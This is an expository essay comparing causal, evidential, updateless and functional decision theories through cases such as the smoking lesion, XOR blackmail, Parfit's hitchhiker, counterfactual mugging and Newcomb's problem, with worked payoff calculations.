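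The causal calculation looks odd when the other player is an exact copy that receives exactly the same inputs. Suppose a CDT agent is 99% sure that the copy will defect. She calculates that cooperating is worth 0.02, although she knows that she will get 2 if she cooperates. This is because she gives 99% of the weight to the outcome in which she cooperates alone, which cannot occur. Lewis would still defect. He says that however certain two players are that they will decide alike, each does better by defecting than he would have done by cooperating, because the other's choice would not have changed.

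He also points out that for most people, the nearest thing to a replica is another person in the same predicament, which makes Prisoner's Dilemmas the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems. But the likeness between two people is much harder to quantify than the likeness between two copies of a program. A voter might reason that if she votes, thousands of people like her probably vote too. EDT supports this only if their turnout really is more likely given that she votes *for this reason*. Most of them vote out of habit or duty and have never thought about correlation, so her decision is evidence mainly about the few who reason as she does. EDT also counts evidence about the past. If her kindness today is slight evidence that people of her temperament were kind a century ago, EDT counts that in favour of kindness. Someone who is quite sure about cooperating with an exact copy may still hesitate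 to accept this.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The standard objection to EDT uses a medical case close to the gene example that Spohn discusses. A lesion causes both cancer and smoking, but smoking is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to the agent, cancer is worth −1,000, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, the expected value under EDT seems to be 10 − 800, or −790, for smoking and −200 for abstaining. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, although abstaining can't remove a lesion. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news".

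Defenders of EDT reply that she has more evidence than these figures reflect. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If she feels that desire (the "tickle"), she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. The desire is said to "screen off" the act from the lesion. If 70% of people who feel the desire have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke, then smoking is worth −690 and abstaining −700, so an EDT agent smokes.

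The reply works only if the agent can observe whatever links the lesion to her choice. It fails if the lesion changes how strongly she wants things without her noticing, or if it affects her choice without going through her desires. Ellery Eells tried to answer this objection with what he called a metatickle, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that any common cause must influence a rational agent through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the cause from her act. Jeffrey argued similarly that an agent chooses using the probabilities she holds at the end of deliberation, when she knows nearly as much about the other prisoner as she will after acting.

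Lewis granted in 1981 that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are unsure exactly how strong their desires are.

The tickle defence's more important drawback here is that if self-knowledge screens off the lesion, it may also screen off the predictor and the copy, in which case an EDT agent takes both boxes and defects. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed that result because they wanted EDT to agree with CDT. Ahmed uses the defence for realistic medical cases but still endorses taking one box, so he needs the predictor to know something the agent doesn't learn through introspection.

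### Deliberating until the correlation is gone

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks whether deliberation would take an EDT agent as far as Eells and Jeffrey supposed. Brian Skyrms had modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent becomes steadily more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box looks better at first. Skyrms assumed that as she becomes certain of what she will do, the probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing move closer together. With the usual prizes, the two acts are equally good when these probabilities differ by 0.001. If she then becomes surer that she will one-box, two-boxing looks better, and if she becomes less sure, one-boxing does. From many starting points, she therefore ends up almost certain that she will take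 one box but never quite decides.

Huttegger changes one assumption in Skyrms's model, that the agent stops learning about herself when the two acts come out equal. He sees no reason for her to stop while her act and the prediction are still correlated, so in his model she keeps examining her own attitudes and the gap keeps closing. She may lean towards one box for a while, but when the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to favour taking both, and she ends up certain that she will.

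He calls the result modest. It holds for an agent who acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that only her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses determine her choice. If she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection, the gap may remain and she may take one box. An opponent with her source code could easily know that much. The payoffs also matter, since against a copy, with *r* at 0.5, introspection only has to halve a perfect correlation before she defects.

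### Paying for good news

Levinstein and Soares think EDT fails even without a hidden lesion. In their case, XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for 1,000 dollars. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

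- she has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and she will not pay on receiving it.

The letter explains all this, so an EDT agent who receives it reasons that if she pays, she must be in the first situation and loses only 1,000 dollars, but if she refuses, she must be in the second and has lost 1,000,000. She therefore pays. Levinstein and Soares object that whether there were termites was settled before the letter came. A CDT agent holds the probability of termites fixed, sees that paying makes her 1,000 dollars poorer either way, and refuses. An agent following functional decision theory also refuses.

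The damage is clear from comparing people who would pay with people who would refuse. Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never errs. People who would pay get a letter whenever their house is sound, which is 99% of the time, and they lose $10,990 on average, $10,000 from termites and $990 from payments. People who would refuse get a letter only when they have termites, and they lose $10,000 on average. Both groups have termites equally often. Being disposed to pay brings a person more letters and no protection from termites, so by the definition used for programs she is exploitable in a way that a CDT agent is not.

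According to the tickle defence, if the homeowner knows her own disposition as well as the predictor does, she can already infer from the letter whether she has termites, so paying gives her no further evidence and she refuses. But an EDT agent pays as long as refusing makes termites more likely by over 0.001, and the threshold for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is the same because the sums at stake are the same. Self-knowledge good enough to make her refuse would therefore also lead her to take both boxes. An evidentialist who wants the million has to explain why introspection works in one case and not in the other, or accept that the homeowner pays.

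### What an observation takes away

Ordinary blackmail defeats EDT for a simpler reason, which is that EDT conditions on what the agent has already observed. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Her observations *x* include the full box, so P(full | *a*, *x*) is 1 for either act. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 dollars to her and taking both is worth 1,001,000, so she takes both. The predictor foresees that she would do this, and so usually leaves the box empty.

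The hitchhiker in the city, the blackmail victim and the responder in the ultimatum game all do badly under EDT because it ranks an agent's acts as CDT does once she is certain of the state. EDT can therefore replace CDT when an agent faces copies of herself or predictions she can't see, but it can't make her keep a commitment after she has observed the state. An opponent can get an EDT agent to give in just by letting her see that he has already moved.

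An evidential decision theorist may even pay to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box. Suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy lets her look inside before she chooses, and also foresees whether she will look. If she looks, she will take both boxes, so she expects 11,000 dollars. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and expects 990,000. She would therefore pay up to 979,000 dollars not to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

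Before she learns what the boxes contain, an EDT agent commits herself more thoroughly than a CDT agent does. In one case, the agent can rewrite herself on 10 March, after an early predictor has filled one pair of boxes and before a late predictor fills another. A CDT agent builds a successor that takes both boxes from the early predictor and one from the late predictor. For an EDT agent, building that successor is evidence that the early predictor foresaw it. If the early predictor is right 99% of the time, she values that successor at 1,011,000 dollars and one that always takes one box at 1,990,000, so she builds the one that always takes one box. But if she looks inside the early box on 9 March, she builds the successor that takes both early boxes. Some theorists therefore keep the evidential formula but apply it to whole policies, ranking them by the probabilities the agent had before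 she looked.

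## Choosing a policy in advance: resolute choice and updateless decision theory

Under both CDT and EDT, Parfit's hitchhiker keeps her money because she evaluates her options once she is already safe. If she had evaluated whole plans in the desert, she would have found it best to take the ride and pay. Several philosophers, and later a group of writers on the online forum LessWrong, have argued that an agent should evaluate plans in this way and then carry out the best one. The most general plans are policies, which assign an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent follows her policy even if, after the observation, another act would leave her better off.

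### Dispositions and resolute plans

David Gauthier used an early form of the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to argue that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most when the time comes to act, even if that means breaking an agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating them. Others will therefore make agreements with her that they would refuse to make with a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier concludes that it is rational both to have the constrained maximiser's disposition and to act on it.

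The argument fails if nobody can detect dispositions, because a straightforward maximiser could then pose as a constrained one and cheat everybody. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. The payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma show how much this assumption has to deliver. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other encounters both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are:

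Constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*

Constraint therefore has the higher expected utility when *p*/*q* is above 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, constrained agents must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must be above eleven.

Parfit argued that a disposition can be beneficial without making the resulting acts rational. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but that what the man did under its influence was not. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a student thesis at Oxford, replies that the drugged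 behaviour is part of the course of action with the best outcome, so it is rational under a theory that evaluates whole courses of action. The man still needs the drug because the robber is not a predictor and cannot otherwise tell which plan he is following.

Edward McClennen developed the idea as a theory of choice over time in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts resolute choosers with sophisticated ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point and discards any plan she expects to abandon. In the desert she discards "take the ride and pay", and the driver leaves her there. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and treats having adopted it as a reason to follow it. In the city she could still keep the money but chooses to pay, whereas a CDT agent who binds herself has removed the option of keeping it.

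In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the issue precisely by distinguishing two properties of plans. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be rational to choose it from a list of all possible plans. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at every step. Dynamic consistency is the principle that a plan has one property exactly when it has the other. For a CDT hitchhiker in the desert, the plan to ride and then pay is choosable but not implementable, because paying would be irrational once the hitchhiker reached the city. McClennen restores consistency by letting the plan determine what is rational later.

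### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

A defender of the standard theories can reply that the hitchhiker's trouble lies in her circumstances. *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) makes this reply for puzzles about endless sequences of choices. In one, a man has just arrived in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, after which he will return to Purgatory for good. He accepts, and at the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each offer is a good one, so he accepts them all and never leaves Hell. If he had stopped after *n* days in Hell, he would have had 2*n* days in Heaven.

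The man could have saved himself by binding himself at the start to stop at some point. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that standard decision theory is not at fault, because a rule is not bad just because it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The same principle would excuse CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent who could bind herself in time would take one box. It would also excuse losses from circular preferences, which few decision theorists want to defend. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A and pays a small fee for each swap until she is back at A with less money. She could have avoided this by binding herself to keep A, so the principle implies that her losses do not count against her preferences. Yet such losses are the usual reason for calling circular preferences irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding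 and Its Consequences*, traces the principle's implications through several debates and suggests rejecting it.

Meacham's alternative is a theory he calls cohesive. It has the agent act as she would have bound herself to act, whether or not she ever had the chance. She chooses the policy π with the highest value of the following sum, as Barnett presents it:

Σᵢ Cr(ICᵢ) · Σₒ ICᵢ(*o* : π) · U(*o*)

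Each ICᵢ is a possible set of initial credences, the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. Cr(ICᵢ) is how confident she is in that set. The colon stands for whichever relation between policy and outcome, causal or evidential, turns out to be relevant.

### Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai reached a similar theory by asking what a program should do. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), the agent is a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. Dai models the world as another program, or as several candidate programs, which run S at various points. The agent considers how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and picks the output that leads to the runs it likes best.

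McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, condenses the proposal into a formula. Let E be a full description of how all the world programs run, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that they run in that way if S returns Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of:

Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

In the sum, E ranges over all the possible descriptions. Dai calls the source of the probabilities M a "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works.

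The agent never deletes a world that its observations have ruled out, which is why people came to call the theory updateless. If a world program never runs S on X and does not otherwise depend on the output, it adds the same amount to the value of every option, and the agent can ignore it. In many situations the theory therefore gives the same results as ordinary learning. In Dai's example, the program has to predict each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy gives red a probability of 5/10 on the first draw and, if the first ball was red, 4/9 on the second, so an agent that follows this policy still responds to what it sees.

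Dai later found a gap in this first version. Suppose a predictor copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy picks A or B without communicating, and each gets 10 dollars if their picks differ. Copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 would do if copy 1 picked A. If it assumes copy 2 would pick the same letter, both options are worth nothing, and if it assumes the opposite letter, both are worth 10 dollars. Either way the options tie, so copy 1 might as well pick A. But copy 2 runs the same code, so it also picks A, and both get nothing. A mathematical intuition that happened to assign A to copy 1 and B to copy 2 would avoid this, but the theory does not provide one.

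The repaired version, UDT1.1, ranks entire maps from inputs to outputs. Of the four maps here, the two that give the copies different letters are worth 10 and the other two are worth 0. Both copies break the tie between the two best maps in the same way, so they choose the same map, and each then follows the map's entry for its own number. The drawback is the amount of computation, since two acts and 10 possible inputs give 1,024 maps to compare, and 20 inputs give more than a million.

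In the notation used for CDT and EDT, the rule is:

Updateless: choose the π with the highest Σ P(*o* | π) · U(*o*), then perform π(*x*)

The observation *x* no longer appears inside the probability. It serves only to look up the act.

### Three cases with numbers

The hitchhiker and the blackmail victim both gain from this rule. The third standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. He asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails, and gives her $10,000 if it lands heads and he predicts that she would have paid on tails. He then visits her, explains all this and tells her the coin landed tails. She had no warning, she will never meet him again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

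The table gives each policy's average result before the agent has observed anything, then the result of the corresponding act once she has. The driver is right 99% of the time, a blackmailer turns up with probability 0.5 and wrongly expects payment with probability 0.02, and the predictor in the coin case is always right.

| Case | Policy | Average beforehand | Result after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
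| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay in the city | −10,990 | −1,000 |
| | Keep the money | −990,000 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Pay | −5 | −10 |
| | Refuse | −1 | −100 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | 4,950 | −100 |
| | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases, the policy with the better average requires the act with the worse result. CDT and EDT choose by the last column, and an updateless agent chooses by the second-to-last. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference entry, CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging, because an agent who follows either would agree to the deal beforehand but refuse to pay when asked.

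Paying can be the better policy even when the predictor is often wrong. Paying the driver is better if he is right more than 50.03% of the time. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor who is right with probability *p* makes paying worth 5,000*p* − 50 and refusing worth 5,000(1 − *p*), so paying is better when *p* is above 50.5%. Refusing blackmail requires a more accurate predictor. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 20% of the time, refusing costs 10 on average and paying costs 5, so an updateless victim pays. At an error rate of 2%, an updateless victim refuses, but some victims will still receive a letter from a blackmailer who misjudged them and lose 100.

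An updateless agent also does better than the successor that a CDT agent would build to replace itself. That successor still gives in to blackmailers who acted before it was built, and still takes both boxes from predictors who did. An updateless agent refuses those blackmailers and takes one box from those predictors, because it ranks its policies by probabilities from before anyone had read its code.

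### Causal and evidential scores for a policy

Ranking policies leaves open what "if the agent has policy π" means, just as ranking acts did. An evidential theorist conditions on the policy and asks what it would be evidence of. A causal theorist supposes that the agent acquires the policy and follows its effects. (Combining acts or policies with causal, evidential or functional scoring gives six theories.)

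Barnett takes the causal option and calls it policy-based causal decision theory. The agent chooses the act prescribed by the policy with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(policy = π)) · U(*o*). For Newcomb's problem, Barnett uses the same causal diagram as an ordinary CDT agent, in which the policy causes both the act and the prediction. The CDT agent intervenes on the act, which does not affect the prediction, whereas Barnett's agent intervenes on the policy, which does, so she takes one box. Barnett suspects that the theory is equivalent to Spohn's, with a clearer account of what the common cause is.

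The causal and evidential scores can favour different policies in the smoking lesion case. If people whose policy is to smoke have the lesion much more often than people whose policy is to abstain, the evidential score favours abstaining, as it did for single acts. The causal score treats the lesion as equally likely under either policy, so it favours smoking. Barnett therefore prefers the causal score. However, the evidential agent abstains only if the lesion affects which policy people have. If it only gives them a desire to smoke, then having the policy "smoke if I feel the desire" is no evidence of a lesion, so she adopts that policy and smokes.

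An evidential agent who chooses a policy before the letter comes handles XOR Blackmail without difficulty, although Barnett also counts the case in favour of causal scoring. Her choice of policy gives her no evidence about termites, so she compares average losses, which are lower for people who would refuse to pay. An evidential agent who has read the letter pays only because she conditions on having received it.

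Barnett's policy theory does not require people to act as if they had made every commitment they should have made. In his example, a gym membership costs 600 dollars and is worth 550, and anyone who preregistered last year gets a discount of 100. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of 50, but the agent cannot remember whether she preregistered. If *p* is her probability that she did, joining now is worth 100*p* − 50, so she should join only if *p* is at least 0.5. The theory agrees with CDT here because, when the agent is uncertain about her past act, it treats that act as independent of the policy she is choosing.

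### Paying for something that did not happen

Nesov presents his case as a puzzle and states the objection himself. The coin has landed tails, so the agent will never receive the 10,000 dollars, and giving up 100 looks absurd. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot take comfort in having received the money in another branch of the universe. An agent who pays acts on a possibility that she knows did not occur.

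Defenders reply that she had an advantage beforehand, because people who would pay expect 4,950 dollars from such a meeting and people who would refuse expect nothing. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation has to do it when the situation arises. A causal theorist can accept that the agent wants to be that sort of person and still deny that this gives her a reason to pay now.

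A more familiar example makes paying look less strange. A neighbour spends 100 dollars of his own money on a lottery ticket for an absent friend, with a 50% chance of winning 10,000 dollars. The ticket loses, and he asks her for his 100 dollars back. Several commenters would pay him. But the friend may hope for similar favours in future, and the neighbour bought the ticket without first predicting whether she would repay him. These differences from the original case give us less reason to think the intuition carries over to it.

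In another variant, a policy of always paying is certain to come out ahead. The predictor asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, then pays 10,000 dollars if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays gains 9,900 dollars, and someone who never pays gains nothing. This is a strong argument against CDT, because a CDT agent refuses on both sides. It is a weaker argument for ignoring observations, because an EDT agent might also pay, since her paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails.

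Barnett accepts that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging but admits to having no compelling argument from that case alone. Barnett's support comes from Parfit's hitchhiker, where an agent who ignores the observation that she is safe can make a reliable promise to pay. An important difference is that the hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the sort of person who pays, while the agent who pays the mugger has gained nothing from her disposition and never will.

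That difference suggests a compromise in which an agent keeps to a policy only as long as having it has left her better off than she would have been without it. She would pay the driver and refuse the mugger, which many people find natural. But she would also give in to blackmail. Once she has the letter, her policy of refusing has failed to deter the sender and is about to cost her 100 instead of 10, so she drops it and pays. A blackmailer who can foresee this sends the letter. To deter him, she has to be willing to refuse even after her policy has failed, which is much closer to paying the mugger than the compromise allows.

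### A theory of commitment

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that we stop calling such acts rational but keep recommending them. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is a separate subject about how people should force their future selves to be irrational. Everyone agrees that, before any threat comes, it would be good to commit to refusing blackmail. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. He regards this commitment as good by definition. Someone who makes it will act as the LessWrong theories recommend, without having to believe that her choice alters the past.

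Schmied illustrates how far the commitment goes by adapting a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now dead, would have put the bomb there only if he expected her to choose the right box on seeing it, and he errs once in 10²⁴ times. If she had committed to the left box, she would almost certainly have found it empty. The commitment is therefore worth making as long as burning to death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Schmied's agent weeps, paces the room for an hour, then takes the left box and dies. He thinks readers will find this easier to understand as loyalty to a past self than as a rational choice.

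The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on the post, makes a related distinction between which act is rational and which decision algorithm is rational. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm does not always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between judging single acts by their consequences and judging general rules by theirs.

Schmied's proposal makes the conclusions easier for a causal theorist to accept, but CDT still gives an agent who binds herself no reason to make the commitment cover predictions made before she commits. Schmied answers that nobody has predicted people closely enough to distinguish those who would make the commitment from those who already follow the corresponding theory. That is plausible for most people, but less so for a program whose early versions still exist. Another commenter notes that the great commitment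 makes people updateless only about what they learn after making it. Schmied prefers the LessWrong view and says that his own framing ultimately fails, because he doubts that anyone can avoid the metaphysical questions.

### From which moment, and with which prior?

Every version of the theory uses a set of probabilities to choose the policy, and the answer can depend on which set it uses. If the agent's prior probability of heads is *h*, paying the mugger is the better policy when 10,000*h* is greater than 100(1 − *h*), which means *h* is above about 1%. If she uses her probabilities from before the toss, *h* is 0.5 and she should pay, but if she uses those she has after learning that the coin landed tails, *h* is 0 and she should refuse.

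Her prior also has to cover predictors she has never met. Commenters on Nesov's post imagine a being called No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay the mugger. Suppose she will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Nesov's predictor otherwise. Being a payer is then worth 4,950(1 − *n*) dollars and being a refuser is worth 10,000*n*, so refusing is better if *n* is above about 33%. Defenders reply that No-mega is far-fetched and that a being with the opposite habit is just as likely. But once she has met Nesov's predictor, she knows that he is real, and one commenter asks why she should set aside what she knows about the coin and keep what she knows about him. If she sets aside both, her answer depends on how likely she thought each kind of predictor was before she learned either fact. If she uses everything she knows now, paying only loses her 100 dollars.

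Meacham uses the credences of an agent with no evidence. Barnett objects that these are hard to specify without being arbitrary, and adds, following the philosopher Preston Greene, that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time, not from less evidence. In Barnett's theory, the policy belongs to the earliest physical object that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is its original source code. The agent ignores whatever she observed between that point and the act.

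Barnett uses this to settle a dispute over a blackmail case from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of a program's original code and may release a virus that will cost each of them 150 dollars unless the program pays him 100. He releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he copies the code but before he decides, the program can modify itself so that it will always refuse. If *p* is the probability that he attacks, a CDT program expects to lose 150*p* dollars if it modifies itself and 100*p* if it doesn't, so it doesn't modify itself, and it pays. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a causal theory of policies would have the same result, because the program can no longer affect the copy. Barnett answers that the policy is in the original code, which caused the copy, so choosing to refuse prevents the attack.

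This answer makes the verdict depend on the program's history. Suppose two students each build an agent for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both agents run the same algorithm. If the students copied it from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the board is the common policy, and the agents cooperate. If the professor only told them to use their favourite decision theory and they happened to pick the same one, each policy starts with one student's design. Neither policy causes the other, so the agents defect. The two situations are indistinguishable during play, and in both, each agent can be certain that the other will match its move.

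The choice of starting point can also decide whether an agent pays in counterfactual mugging. If someone writes the program after the coin has landed tails, the program can refuse, because Barnett's rule for ignoring observations does not cover a toss that happened before the code was written. A program that uses Meacham's initial credences pays, because those credences contain no evidence about any coin.

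Evaluating policies from an earlier time doesn't help if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. The digit was never a matter of chance, so an agent can have a prior of 0.5 only if she hasn't calculated it. She pays if she chooses her policy before working out the digit, but refuses if she works it out first. She can't postpone all her calculations, because she needs some of them to find out what the predictor will do. Dai's theory leaves this to the mathematical intuition, and he lists how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

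## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's own algorithm

Choosing a policy in advance protects an agent against threats and offers that she has already seen, but it doesn't help her predict another agent who reasons exactly as she does. In Barnett's case, two students' programs happen to follow the same decision theory. Each program can predict with certainty that the other will match its move, yet both defect because neither policy causes the other. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or models it. The students' programs would then cooperate, because a single output determines both moves.

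### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an early form of the idea in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called it superrationality. A superrational player assumes that other superrational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so she picks the answer that is best for her if they all give it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, she compares only those two outcomes and cooperates. She defects against a player she knows to be a conventional game theorist.

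The shared answer can be to randomize. In one of Hofstadter's cases, a trillionaire writes to 20 people who can't communicate and promises a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram, if exactly one of them does. Sending is free, so conventional players all send one and nobody wins. Superrational players each send one with probability 1/20, so exactly one telegram arrives about 38% of the time.

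Hofstadter denied that one player's choice causes the others to make the same choice. Two people who are good at arithmetic get the same answer to a sum without influencing each other. But his rule covers only players in symmetrical positions, and Newcomb's predictor is not in the same position as the agent.

Yudkowsky presents his timeless decision theory (TDT) as a formal version of superrationality that also covers predictors. He takes up Nozick's 1969 question to one-boxers about how Newcomb's problem differs from medical cases in which it seems right to ignore that an act is evidence of a bad outcome. In Yudkowsky's medical case, chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers of a certain gene, abscesses kill 89% of gum-chewers and 99% of non-chewers, while among non-carriers they kill 8% and 11%. Carriers are more likely to chew gum, so gum-chewers still die more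 often overall.

His answer uses precommitment. With enough warning, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill it. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because that could not change her genes. He concludes that the two problems differ in structure even from a CDT agent's point of view, and that a good theory should lead her to take one box and chew the gum.

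To represent the difference, Yudkowsky changes the causal graph. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. An observer has checked every transistor in both, and a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each answer a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays are independent given her complete knowledge of the machines, so she should give a probability of 25% to seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, and bet accordingly. That is absurd, because she knows that both machines work and will therefore show the same answer.

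Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the uncertainty about the calculation that the observer still has after learning everything about the hardware. Yudkowsky denies that adding it implies that numbers physically act on objects.

A TDT agent represents her own decision in the same way. She adds a node for the output of the computation she is carrying out, and draws arrows from it to her act and to everything else that computation determines. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) treats this as an addition to CDT. On this view, the agent still cuts the arrows that lead into a node and works out what follows, but she does so at the node for her computation instead of the node for her physical act.

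### The formula and subjunctive dependence

FDT builds on TDT. In the notation used for CDT, the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares give is:

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) · U(*o*)

FDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)) · U(*o*)

Here FDT(*x*) is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for what her algorithm returns when she has observed *x*. In the full formula, the algorithm's inputs also include her probabilities and her graph, so the model contains a variable that refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The agent doesn't need to know the variable's value to reason about it, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

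As in CDT, the agent applies "do" by setting one node, recomputing everything its arrows lead to, and leaving the rest unchanged. But the arrows in an FDT agent's graph represent subjunctive dependence, which is broader than causation. Two things are related in this way if both would be different if the same algorithm gave a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Even if their designs differ, when one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. Malfunctions, such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit, weaken this connection but don't remove it. What a scribe copies from the display of a calculator in Paris also depends on the sum, through ordinary causation, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a special case of subjunctive dependence. They don't count coincidences, such as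 the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both being pink, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

In Newcomb's problem, the relevant arrows are:

CDT: act → money; prediction → money

FDT: output of the algorithm → act → money; output of the algorithm → prediction → money

This closely resembles Spohn's reflexive model, in which the decision causes both the act and the prediction. In Spohn's model, however, the decision is an event in the agent's mind, so she has to make it before the predictor makes the prediction. Functional decision theory has no such requirement, because a function's output doesn't occur at a particular time. Levinstein and Soares point out that a prediction made before the agent was born can still depend on her algorithm.

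An FDT agent takes one box only if the prediction depends on how she decides. Levinstein and Soares imagine a blue-eyed FDT agent who learns that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. She takes both boxes, because a different output from her algorithm wouldn't change her eye colour. For the same reason, an FDT agent would agree with Neal and take both boxes if the predictor sorted people by birthplace and height, although an EDT agent who didn't know her own category would take one box.

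CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same act if every correlation between the agent's act and the rest of the world is an effect of the act. They differ only when something the act doesn't cause, such as a prediction, varies with her decision. FDT also needs someone to supply the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory general account of what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't return.

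### Newcomb's problem and the copy

In every problem, an FDT agent finds the node for her algorithm's output on her present observation and sets it to one of the available acts. She then follows the arrows from that node to the possible outcomes and averages their utilities. After doing this for each act, she performs the one with the highest average.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent compares the results of setting her algorithm's output to "one box" and to "both boxes". The output affects both her act and the prediction. If it is "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and she gets an average of 990,000 dollars. If it is "both boxes", the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, and she gets an average of 11,000 dollars. She therefore takes one box. A CDT agent varies her act but holds the prediction fixed, so she calculates that taking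 both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more.

An FDT agent who has been through this reasoning is nearly sure that the opaque box is full, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, this doesn't affect how she evaluates taking the extra thousand. To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her algorithm returning a different answer, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

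EDT gives the same two averages for Newcomb's problem but derives them from the correlation alone. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent may take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs 1,000 dollars. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the 1 dollar. If she took the 100, a cosmic ray would be the likely explanation, so she values that option at about −900 dollars. She therefore almost always takes the smaller amount, just as she believed. CDT and FDT agents both take the 100, because their graphs have no arrow from the choice to the ray.

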